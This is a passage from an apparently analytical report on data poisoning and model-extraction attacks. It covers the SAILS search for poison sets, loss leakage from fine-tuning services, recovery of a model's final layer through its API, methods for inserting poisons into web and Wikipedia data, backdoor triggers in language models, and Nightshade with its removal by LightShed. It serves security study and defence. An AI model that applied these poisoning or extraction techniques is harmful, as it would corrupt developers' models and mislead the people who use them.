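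SAILS learned from 100 random poison sets and then from five rounds of 20 sets, most of which it had predicted would work well. After these 200 trial runs, the researchers fine-tuned the model on each of ten more sets that SAILS ranked highest. The best of the ten succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random sets, which averaged 16%.

The 72% is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of the ten sets by its score on the final test prompts. Results also varied by about seven percentage points between repeated runs. These effects probably do not account for the whole 26-point lead over the best random set. The search was also easier than in the larger Llama tests, because 900 candidate prompts give only about 400,000 possible pairs and SAILS could score most of them. Each trial took about ten minutes of processor time, or about 33 hours for all 200.

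The researchers could not run the gradient-based selectors, which need the model's gradients or activations. However, the experiment only simulated a closed model, since Kimi K2.5's weights are public. Moonshot AI offers them for download on its *Kimi K2.5* page on Hugging Face. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry records that the weights have a modified MIT licence, although the public code repository contains no training code. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker* documentation, the service fine-tunes open-weight models and lets customers download the results. An attacker with enough hardware could therefore have calculated the gradients outside the service. The experiment shows that SAILS works without gradients, but not that it would beat a gradient-based attack on this model.

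The table shows how much the researchers knew or controlled of the nine items that an exact calculation requires, in both the AutoML and Tinker tests.

| Item | Cloud AutoML | Kimi K2.5 through Tinker |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Hidden | Public |
| Loss | Hidden | Customer's choice |
| Starting parameters | Hidden | Public |
| Other training data | Customer's own | Customer's own |
| Optimiser and schedule | Hidden, except for the time limit | Customer's choice |
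| Order and augmentation | Hidden | Customer's choice |
| Tokeniser or preprocessing | Hidden | Customer's own, since the customer sends tokens |
| Filtering and deduplication | Hidden | Customer's choice |
| Later training stages | None before the test | None before the test |

The older AutoML tests were therefore closer to an attack on a closed pipeline than the 2026 test, although the 2026 test used a far larger model.

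### What fine-tuning services return

A customer who cannot see a model's parameters may still receive measurements that depend on them. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google training service for Gemini models that reported the training loss at every step. Customers chose the number of passes through the data, the batch size and the learning rate, and the service shuffled their examples. Some providers also return the probabilities of possible next tokens when a customer uses a model. At the time of the study, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, a few companies returned them for the whole vocabulary, and others did not return them.

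Tinker provides more detail. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* page lists the logarithm of the probability of each target token and the total loss among the outputs, but no gradients. The customer can also define a new loss and calculate part of its gradient. If $\ell_i$ is the log-probability of token *i*, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_i}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell_i$$

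The customer can calculate the first factor in each term from the log-probabilities. The second factor, which measures how the parameters affect each probability, stays on the provider's computers. For the ordinary training loss, the first factor is −1 for every token the model trains on, so it contains no information about the parameters. Thinking Machines' *API Reference* also describes an option that returns the most likely alternatives at each position in a prompt.

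Loss values can still reveal something about a gradient. Suppose that the provider takes one small step of plain gradient descent on a training example *p*. The attacker's loss then changes by about

$$-\eta\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_p$$

A customer who could measure this change in loss would learn how well the two gradients align, which is closely related to what gradient matching optimises. But the measurement is a single number, while each gradient has an entry for every parameter. The customer could not tell from that number how to improve the example, and would need another measurement for every new candidate. After a full fine-tuning run, the change in loss reflects many steps and the interactions between examples. SAILS uses measurements of that kind without trying to recover a gradient from them.

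Labunets and colleagues found that Gemini's reported losses were noisy but informative. They studied prompt injection rather than data poisoning. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a finished model reads. On two Gemini models, an automated search guided by the reported losses succeeded about 21 percentage points more often than the same search guided by random numbers. The result shows that a training service can leak useful information, but it does not provide a way to calculate poisons, because the losses measured how the existing model responded to a text, not how training on it would change a later model.

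Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google in November 2024. In April 2025 Google limited the settings customers could choose, which stopped them from matching the reported losses to individual examples. The researchers point out that restrictions like these also affect honest customers, who use the same settings and measurements to train their models well. They also found that some other providers' settings did not rule out a similar use.

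### Customers and outsiders

In all these tests, the researchers were customers poisoning their own training runs. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates attackers who corrupt training data from those who weaken a model's safety training through a fine-tuning interface alone. A customer who attacks through the interface chooses every training example and can inspect the trained model. The risk for the provider is that this customer will obtain a model that ignores its safety rules, but the customer's run does not change the model that other people use.

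An outsider who wants to poison someone else's fine-tuning run has to get examples into that person's dataset, usually without knowing what else is in it. The outsider also cannot choose the training settings or request 200 trial runs on the victim's data. These limits matter more for SAILS than for plain backdoor data, because the sets SAILS chooses can fail when the clean data changes.

An outsider could also become a customer of the service the victim uses. Fine-tuning the same base model on similar data there would reproduce many of the provider's hidden settings without revealing them, and the outsider could measure which poisons worked. None of the experiments tested whether poisons chosen this way would transfer to another customer's run with different data. The Kimi test comes closest, but it used the same data for the trial and the victim's run.

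### Why there are so few tests

Cost is a modest obstacle for fine-tuning. Labunets and colleagues spent less than $10 in total on their attacks because Google did not charge for fine-tuning Gemini at the time, although each attack took 15 to 60 hours. Providers may be a greater obstacle, since uploading harmful examples could breach a service's terms of use, and a provider can change its service so that nobody can repeat an earlier test.

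Many researchers avoid these problems by using models they can train themselves. For example, the 2026 survey tested two poisoning methods by retraining all the parameters of three base models, which requires access to their weights.

Pretraining is much harder to test. Outsiders cannot buy a trial pretraining run from a commercial developer, and poisoning a real one would mean attacking a product that other people will use. Researchers such as Souly and colleagues therefore pretrain their own smaller models.

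Results from Hu and colleagues also show why a few runs on a closed service would reveal little about how well an attack works. In one test of the rare-string trigger, they trained three copies of their largest model, changing only the random choices. After the final training stage, the models produced the malicious command in 1.9% to 22.4% of single attempts, averaging 12.5%. The average immediately after pretraining was only 1.1%, so a developer who tested the model then could have badly underestimated the backdoor.

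## What outsiders can learn about a closed pipeline

Unlike a customer of a fine-tuning service, who supplies the data and often chooses the settings, an outsider who wants to poison a company's next model does neither. For the nine items that an exact calculation requires, this attacker has to rely on what the company publishes, what its products reveal and how well another model can replace the victim's.

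### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. The drop is probably due in part to stricter questions, since only nine questions stayed the same, but some companies had also stopped publishing certain facts.

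Thirty-four of the questions concern the data, computing power, code and methods behind a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three or less on these, while IBM scored all 34. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI gave none of the information the index covers about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Only IBM released code that others could use to train and run its model.

The index covers models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI selected the largest category on the form for text, more than ten trillion tokens. It lists web pages, reference works, source code, material from partners, synthetic text and text written by people, all filtered for quality and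 safety. For the earlier GPT-5.2, OpenAI named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products with the same parameters, describes their training data as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. It mentions deduplication and classification among Anthropic's cleaning methods. An attacker who reads both companies' documents learns that the companies filter their data but not what the filters remove.

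The table gives the position for the latest closed models of frontier developers.

| Item | Status | What an outsider can find |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Can be inferred in outline | Almost certainly a Transformer, with a rough size from tests of the finished model |
| Loss | Can be inferred for pretraining | Next-token prediction, but not any penalties or the details of later objectives |
| Starting parameters | Hidden | Either random numbers or an earlier private model |
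| Other training data | Partly public | Types of source and a few names such as Common Crawl, but not the proportions or the private data |
| Optimiser and schedule | Hidden | Adam or something similar is a reasonable guess |
| Order of the data | Hidden | Nothing |
| Tokeniser | Public for some models | The full vocabulary, where the developer publishes it |
| Filtering and deduplication | Hidden | That the developer does both |
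| Later training stages | Hidden beyond an outline | The names and aims of the stages, from about half of the 13 companies in the index |

An attacker has the least need to know the starting parameters and the order of the data, since attacks built with surrogate models have worked without that knowledge. It is more important to know how the data is filtered and what later training the model gets, because these determine whether a poison reaches the model and whether its effect lasts.

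### What a tokeniser reveals

A published tokeniser also contains information about training data. Most developers build their tokenisers by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The tokeniser lists the merges in the order they happened, so outsiders can see which combinations were most common in the text the developer used.

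*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to infer the mixture of languages and code in the text used to train a tokeniser. It puts the share of non-English text at 39% for GPT-4o's tokeniser, and finds that about 60% of the text for the tokenisers of GPT-3.5 and Claude was code. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests whether the text included one particular dataset. Common words become tokens whichever datasets the developer uses, so the test relies on rare entries that would probably be missing if the developer had left the dataset out.

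An attacker could use such results to choose training data for a surrogate model. However, developers may build a tokeniser from a different data mixture than they train the model on, and a tokeniser contains no information about filters they apply afterwards.

### Recovering part of a model through its API

Customers query a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which returns text and sometimes probabilities. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this output to recover the final layer of several OpenAI models.

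For a prompt *p*, the earlier layers of a language model produce a list of *h* numbers, *g*(*p*), called the hidden state. The final layer is a matrix *W* with one row for every token in the vocabulary. It turns the hidden state into a raw score for each token:

$$z(p) = W\, g(p)$$

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens and *h* may be only a few thousand, so the scores for different prompts are strongly related. If the attacker collects the scores for *n* prompts as the columns of a matrix *Q*, every column is a combination of the same *h* columns of *W*. Once *n* exceeds *h*, further prompts add no independent columns, and the number at which this happens is the width of the model. A standard decomposition of *Q* then gives the final layer itself, up to an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix *G*:

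$$\tilde{W} = W G$$

No service returned the scores of all tokens, but OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues used this bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, along with a fixed reference token. They compared each of the four with the reference and repeated this to work through the vocabulary.

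They recovered the final layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they found the widths for $200 and $800 and estimated that recovering the full final layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish them. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

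The final layer holds a small share of a model's parameters, about 2% in the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model, which has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to the other layers.

The layer could give a poisoner a little information about gradients. For one predicted token, write π for the model's probabilities and *y* for a list with a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The gradient with respect to the final layer is $(\pi - y)\, g(p)^{\top}$, so the inner product of the gradients from two texts is

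$$\big[(\pi_1 - y_1) \cdot (\pi_2 - y_2)\big]\; \big[g(p_1) \cdot g(p_2)\big]$$

If *G* were only a rotation, an attacker who also had the full scores could in principle calculate both factors and measure how well the two texts align in that layer. The efficient method that Carlini and colleagues used leaves a more general *G*, which distorts the second factor. Even with a perfect copy of the layer, the attacker could not calculate which words to change, because the hidden state depends on all the layers that are still private.

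### What providers changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return log-probabilities only for the tokens the model generates and no longer let customers bias token scores.

Ellis and colleagues still estimated a model's width under these restrictions. They sent unusual prompts that made the next token very unpredictable, sampled that token up to a million times per prompt, and kept the tokens that appeared for most prompts. This gave them enough log-probabilities to apply the same kind of decomposition. They then estimated the number of layers from how quickly the model's response time grew with prompt length.

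The average error in width was 23% across 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. For models with at least three billion parameters, the average errors in depth and total size were about 50%. The method typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at one dollar per million tokens. The timing estimates also require some knowledge of the provider's hardware and software, and Ellis and colleagues did not test them on a commercial service.

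If a provider still allows biases, hiding the probabilities may not protect the model's raw scores. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) used rounding errors in the model's arithmetic to recover information about these scores from the generated tokens alone. They also extracted the final layer of a small model this way, again up to an unknown transformation. Their tests used public models and made specific assumptions about the arithmetic.

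A simpler method estimates a model's size from its answers alone. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, on the principle that a model needs parameters to store facts it cannot work out. Li fitted the relation between score and size on 93 open-weight models and used it to estimate the size of closed ones. The 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in either direction, so for an estimate of one trillion parameters it runs from about 300 billion to three trillion. If a model often refuses to answer, its score gives only a lower bound on its size.

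Such rough estimates may be enough to choose a surrogate's size, since poisons in *Winter Soldier* transferred between models whose sizes differed tenfold. But the surrogate's design may matter more than its size, as it did in the image tests, and none of these API methods reveals a model's design in much detail.

### Open-weight and distilled surrogates

An attacker who cannot calculate gradients on the closed model can look for a related model with public weights. OpenAI and Google, for example, keep their main models closed but have released the weights of gpt-oss and Gemma. An open model from the same company may share a tokeniser, data sources and engineering practices with the closed one, which should make it a better surrogate than a model from an unrelated developer.

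How much better is uncertain, because *Winter Soldier* tested only surrogates trained much like the victim. A company's open model may have different training data or a different design from its closed one. Developers that release model weights can also be secretive about data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release the weights of their flagship models, yet their average score in the transparency index was 30.

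An outsider may be able to tell how closely two models are related. Li compared the wrong answers that models give about obscure facts. Models that share weights often make the same mistakes, while a model trained again from scratch makes different ones. An attacker could use this test to look for signs that a company had built its new model on an older one. That would help most if the older model's weights were public, because the attacker would then have the new model's starting parameters.

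An attacker can also use distillation, training a surrogate to imitate the closed model's outputs. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports that imitations of commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere were accurate and inexpensive to make. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers so that search engines can compare the texts by meaning. The paper also warns that an attacker could use such an imitation to write passages that rank highly in someone else's search results.

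That attack targets a finished model, so it needs a surrogate with similar outputs. A poisoner needs a surrogate that responds to training in a similar way, and similar outputs do not guarantee this. Consider two models that both add their inputs:

$$f_A(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 \qquad f_B(x) = c\,(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)$$

All the parameters equal 1, so the two models give the same output for every input. Suppose the attacker trains each model on a poison at (1, 0) to change its output at (0, 1). In model A, the gradients of the output at these two points are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine is zero, so a small training step on the poison does not change the output at (0, 1). In model B, which also has the parameter *c*, the gradients are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Their cosine is one half, so the same step changes the output at (0, 1).

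An attacker whose surrogate matched the closed model's answers perfectly but was the wrong kind of model would therefore completely misjudge the poison's effect. Large models trained on similar text probably differ less than that, and distilling from a closed model might still improve an attacker's surrogate. But the attacker can't measure that improvement by how well the surrogate imitates the closed model's answers.

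### Insiders and stolen weights

An employee who can read the training code, the data and the saved checkpoints has full white-box access. If they can also edit the data without review, openly mislabelled examples or plain backdoor documents would probably be enough to poison the model. Gradients would be more useful to an insider who expects colleagues to inspect the data.

Someone who steals a finished model's weights has less than an insider, because the training run is over and the weights do not include its data or settings. The weights become much more useful if the company trains the model further, because the thief then has the starting parameters of the next run.

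Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclose measures to prevent the theft of their weights. Wan and colleagues treat this as an improvement over the end of 2024, when 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their weights had published nothing about it. The disclosures don't show how well the measures would work against a determined thief.

### Pipelines that expose more

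Many companies build private models by fine-tuning an open-weight model on their own data. The architecture, tokeniser and starting parameters are then public, which makes influence estimates more accurate.

The company may not reveal which public model it used, but outsiders can often find out. Li cites LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that identified, with more than 95% accuracy, which of 42 model versions was behind an API. Finlayson and colleagues report that a single complete set of output probabilities can be enough to identify the source model. Outsiders can also recover private parameters when the rest are public. Carlini and colleagues describe earlier work that extracted the private final layer of a model whose other layers came from a public one.

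The attacker would still lack the company's training data and settings, and would also have to get poisoned examples into a dataset that may consist of internal documents or customer records.

Federated learning exposes even more because a server repeatedly sends the current model parameters to many participants, such as people's phones, during training. Each participant trains the model on local data and returns the changes, so a malicious one can send back false changes instead of poisoning any data.

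Researchers disagree about how much damage such participants could do in practice. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, studied attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. They argue that an attacker could control only a tiny share of the devices in a real system, and found that simple, lightweight defences were very effective under that limit. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, agree that an attacker is unlikely to take over a large share of the genuine devices in a system with millions of them. They propose adding fake participants instead, and report that these could greatly reduce accuracy despite standard defences. The threat therefore depends largely on how well the operator checks who is taking part.

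| Item | Private fine-tuning of a public model | Federated learning, for a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Public | Known |
| Loss | Can usually be inferred | Known |
| Starting parameters | Public | Known in each round that the participant joins |
| Other training data | Hidden | Hidden |
| Optimiser and schedule | Hidden, though defaults are a good guess | Known for the participant's own training, hidden for the server |
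| Order of the data | Hidden | Known for the participant's own data only |
| Tokeniser or preprocessing | Public tokeniser, private preparation of data | Known |
| Filtering and deduplication | Hidden | The server's checks are hidden |
| Later training stages | Hidden | Hidden |

### Getting data into the training set

None of this knowledge helps an attacker who cannot get data into the training set. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies of commercial model services, classifies attackers who can only query a model separately from those who control its training data.

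*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence on how to insert data. Many image datasets consist of links and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a website's domain name expires, someone else can buy it and replace the images, and later users receive the new images with the old captions. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two large public datasets.

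The same paper describes a way to poison training data through Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles on a regular schedule. An attacker who predicts when an article will be copied can edit it just before. Volunteers may remove the edit minutes later, but it stays in the copy. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have poisoned about 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles this way if no other defence had stopped the edits.

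The researchers recommended that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code that changes if the file changes. Several maintainers have since done so. A user who checks the hashes will reject images that have been replaced, but also images that their owners have only resized. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in a random order, or giving volunteers enough time to remove bad edits before each copy.

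These measures protect existing collections from later changes, but someone can still publish a new page and wait for a crawler to collect it. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, and describes its policy of respecting site owners' instructions where appropriate. Site owners can look for that name in their server logs, and anyone can check whether Common Crawl holds a page, but neither check shows whether a developer kept the page for training.

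An attacker who publishes web pages can expect to reach mainly the data for pretraining, the stage furthest from the finished model. Besides web data, OpenAI lists data from partners and text written for the company among its sources, and Hu and colleagues assume that developers usually select the data for later stages privately.

### What hidden processing does to a poison

Between the crawl and the training run, a developer discards some documents, merges duplicates and decides how often to use each source. If an attacker publishes *N* documents, the number of times the model trains on one of them is roughly

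$$n = N \cdot c \cdot q \cdot u \cdot w$$

Here *c* is the share that the crawler collects, *q* the share of those that pass the filters, *u* the share that remain after deduplication and *w* the average number of times the developer uses each remaining document. An outsider knows none of the four factors. If, for illustration, they were 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, one document in 20 would reach the model, and an attacker who needs 250 would have to publish 5,000.

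An attacker who writes plain poisons can make up for these losses by publishing more of them. This costs little, and the attacker can vary the documents to avoid deduplication. Hu and colleagues generated theirs from 10,000 technical topics and 50 styles, such as forum answers and manual pages. For the poisons that imitated conversations, they used 32 public chat formats and left out the victim's, to simulate an attacker who did not know it. But they inserted the documents into a corpus that others had already filtered, so they did not measure how many would have passed the filters.

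Finely tuned poisons are likely to lose more at each step. Quality filters or deduplication could remove most of the garbled, repeated passages in *Winter Soldier*. In the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, some poisons worked only as a set, so losing one could make the rest ineffective. If a set needs four documents and each has an independent 50% chance of reaching the model, the chance that all four arrive is 1 in 16.

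Some developers also use language models to rewrite web pages before training. OpenAI and Anthropic both report using synthetic data, but neither says in the documents described here whether this includes rewritten pages. Rewriting would probably destroy most poisons whose effect depends on an exact sequence of tokens, much as reducing the number of colours destroyed the image poisons in the photographs-of-cars experiment. A document that states a false rule in ordinary prose could keep its effect if the rewriting preserved the rule, the trigger and the attacker's command. A natural file path seems more likely to survive than a string of rare punctuation marks, which a cleaning program might replace. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Bouaziz and colleagues tested their poisons against rewriting, so these are predictions from how the attacks work.

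The data mixture also affects optimised poisons through the surrogate on which the attacker calculates gradients, because the surrogate's parameters depend on its training data. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test a surrogate trained on a very different mixture from the victim's. A frontier developer's mixture includes private and synthetic data that the attacker cannot copy, and the developer may change the mixture before the next run. The attacker also does not know when that run will happen, so the surrogate may be a year or more out of date by the time the victim trains on the poison.

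## Practitioner surveys and poisoning in the field

Researchers have asked people at ordinary companies that train their own models which attacks worry them and how much outsiders can access. Documents from frontier developers reveal little about the many companies of this kind.

### What practitioners worry about

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with a developer and a member of the security staff at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as healthcare and finance. The interviewers read out a list of 11 attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Poisoning came first with ten votes, followed by model stealing with six. Backdoors, a separate option, received four. The published votes add up to 29, although each organisation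 could choose only one attack. An error of one vote would not change the ranking.

The question was about harm, not likelihood, and only five of the organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning stood out because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. A financial technology company mentioned Tay when explaining its choice. Tay's users manipulated it by typing messages, so the ranking reflects a fear of corrupted data in general rather than of gradient-based poisoning.

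Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine-learning systems. *Why do so?*, a later study of practitioners, takes its title from a reply to the same question.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a quantitative survey of practitioners, found cases of poisoning and of evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to fool a finished model. It cites 15 earlier interviews that had found only rudimentary attacks.

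### Who can reach the data and the model

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Between April and July 2023, participants answered up to 43 questions about one of their projects, including whether anyone outside the company could access the project's parts.

| Part of the system | Closed to outsiders | Open to outsiders |
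|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| The model itself | 75.5% | 7.7% |
| Submitting queries | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| Seeing outputs | 37.0% | 49.1% |

The remaining participants gave other answers or none. Only 1.8%, or about five people, said that outsiders could reach all four. Even their systems may not have given an attacker the white-box access that poisoning requires, since the four questions did not cover the optimiser, the data order or the filtering.

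Closed training datasets can include public data. Among participants whose final dataset was closed, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% used some, and 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. An attacker might poison those sources without seeing the company's dataset. Participants who knew more about AI tended to use less public data, as did companies with more mature AI projects.

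Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the assumptions in published attacks. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier survey, the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker could alter more. Fewer than 10.7% of the participants took 10–30% of their data from public sources. About 20% took less than a tenth from them, and 30% took none. The public share of a company's data is an upper limit on what an outsider could alter, because a single attacker is unlikely to control all of it.

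This criticism applies less to the attacks that need the most knowledge. *Witches' Brew* altered at most 1% of the images in its main tests, and the poisons in *Winter Soldier* made up less than 0.005% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that some papers assume budgets below 3% and call for more such work.

Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models that someone else had made. When such a model is public, a gradient-based attacker has access to the starting parameters.

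The answers describe what practitioners believed about their own systems, so they leave out any routes the practitioners did not know about. The sample was skewed towards Europe and North America, and a third of the participants worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees. Many also had small datasets, with 10 to 1,000 numbers per example, unlike the images and text used in most experiments with gradient-based poisoning. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about companies that train large language models.

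### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics and have little reason to use anything else. The researchers came from universities and companies including Meta and Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved gradient calculations.

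They then examined a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers studied a small subset of the rest and found tricks attackers had used for decades.

A contest to fool another phishing detector had a similar result. The winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that research which measures attacks by queries or computation omits the attacker's time. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found that three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort.

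They also describe Facebook's spam detector, where an attacker has to pass four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. Some systems are "invisible" to attackers, who get no usable feedback and may not know a model is involved. A gradient calculated on a copy of one component would have limited use against such a system.

All these cases concern attacks on finished models, so they support the claim about poisoning only indirectly. The argument about effort still applies to poisoning, though. A gradient-based poisoner has to build or find a surrogate model and guess much of the pipeline, whereas in experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 plain documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor.

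The opposing view is that a defender should plan for an attacker who knows the system, because secrecy can fail. An employee may leave, a company may release a model's weights, or a developer may start collecting data from a new public source. Grosse and colleagues argue that security assessments should not depend on query limits, since companies can change them easily. NIST similarly defends the white-box assumption as a test of the worst case.

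Gradients can also help a defender find weaknesses that an attacker might discover by guessing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker who cannot compute gradients would run a similar search, choosing changes at random and keeping the best. Gradients make the search more efficient by showing which changes matter. A test with gradients may therefore reveal in hours what a patient attacker could find by trial and error, although a random search for poisons takes far more computation when every trial requires a training run.

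The harder disagreement is over how much effort to put into defending against this worst case. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) goes further, arguing that most defences against gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detection systems take a lot of resources and achieve little. Checking where data came from and removing duplicates take few resources and work against many kinds of poison, so a developer can justify them without deciding who the attacker is. Differential privacy is harder to justify when it lowers accuracy by 20 points, as it did in the tests by Geiping and colleagues.

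### Nightshade

Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, lets ordinary users make gradient-based poisons without knowing how to calculate a gradient. It alters pictures so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong concepts. It is intended for artists whose work AI companies collect without permission.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on text-to-image models. These models learn from billions of captioned images, but only a small share of the images show any one concept, so an attacker can target that concept with relatively few poisoned images. The attacker needs an open text-to-image model but no access to the victim's model or its other training data.

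Suppose that the attacker wants the victim to draw cats when a user asks for dogs.

1. The attacker collects pictures of dogs with captions that clearly describe dogs.
2. An open model generates typical pictures of cats, which serve as anchors.
3. The attacker changes each dog picture slightly until the open model's image encoder, which turns pictures into lists of numbers, gives it nearly the same numbers as a cat anchor.
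4. The attacker publishes the altered pictures with their original captions.

Writing *E* for the encoder, *x* for the dog picture and *a* for the anchor, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \| E(x + \delta) - E(a) \|^2$$

while keeping the visible difference below a limit. This is close to the feature-collision attack of Shafahi and colleagues and, like it, needs no derivative of the victim's training. A person sees a dog with a correct caption, but a model with a similar encoder receives something like a cat and learns to associate it with the word "dog".

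Shan and colleagues' Nightshade attack could control what SDXL, an open model from Stability AI, drew for a chosen prompt with fewer than 100 poisoned examples. The damage also spread to related concepts. A plain attack that paired captions with the wrong pictures also worked, but it needed several times as many examples. Some of Nightshade's advantage comes from its choice of clear captions and consistent anchor images, which would help without any gradients. Nightshade uses gradients mainly to hide the wrong picture inside one that matches the caption.

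The poisons also worked when the attacker's model differed from the victim's, succeeding between 72% and 90% of the time, depending on the pair. Text-to-image models may suit this attack better than classifiers do because many of them encode images in similar ways. Several filters the researchers tried, including one that looked for captions that did not match their images, offered only limited protection.

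The victim models were one that the researchers trained from scratch on about a million images and three openly available ones that they trained further on 100,000 images each. A hundred poisons are 0.1% of 100,000 images but would be a much smaller share of a commercial developer's full dataset, which would also contain many more clean pictures of the same concept to counteract them.

### Downloads, removal and closed models

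People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days after its release in January 2024. By mid-2025, Nightshade and Glaze had been downloaded more than 8.8 million times in total, according to LightShed's website. Glaze, an older program from the same group, makes an artist's style harder to imitate. Download counts do not measure how many poisoned pictures are online or how many of them share a concept. Poisons from different artists reinforce each other only if they push the same concept in a similar direction.

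Nightshade's makers told users that AI companies would eventually find ways around it and that its changes were more visible on art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds, MediaNama (2024) reports. Their stated aim was to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, to give companies a reason to pay for licences. An attack that companies can remove may still serve that aim if removing it costs enough.

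Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) showed in *LightShed* how a developer could detect and remove Nightshade's changes to pictures. Because anyone can run Nightshade, they used it to produce as many poisoned pictures as they needed and trained a model to recognise the pattern of its changes. The model estimates the change in a new picture and removes it. In their tests, it detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. It also recognised pictures altered by other tools.

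This result depends on public access to the attack, because a private tool would give developers no ready supply of examples to learn from. A new version of Nightshade could use a different method, but releasing it would again give developers examples. Similar contests continue over tools that protect pictures from AI editing. *BlurGuard* (2025) reports that seven cleaning methods readily defeated existing protections but not its own, which avoids the fine detail that such methods remove.

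No published test has shown that Nightshade changed a closed commercial model. An outsider can ask a commercial generator for pictures of dogs and count how many show cats instead. A normal result could mean that the developer never collected the poisoned pictures, removed Nightshade's changes from them, or trained on too few to matter. A strange result would also be hard to attribute to Nightshade without access to the training data.

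### Attacks, demonstrations and protests

Reports of "real-world" attacks on AI often describe researchers' tests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mainly from ATLAS, a public catalogue run by the non-profit MITRE. In some, academics attacked a production system without malice, which showed that the attack was possible but not that anyone else would want to carry it out.

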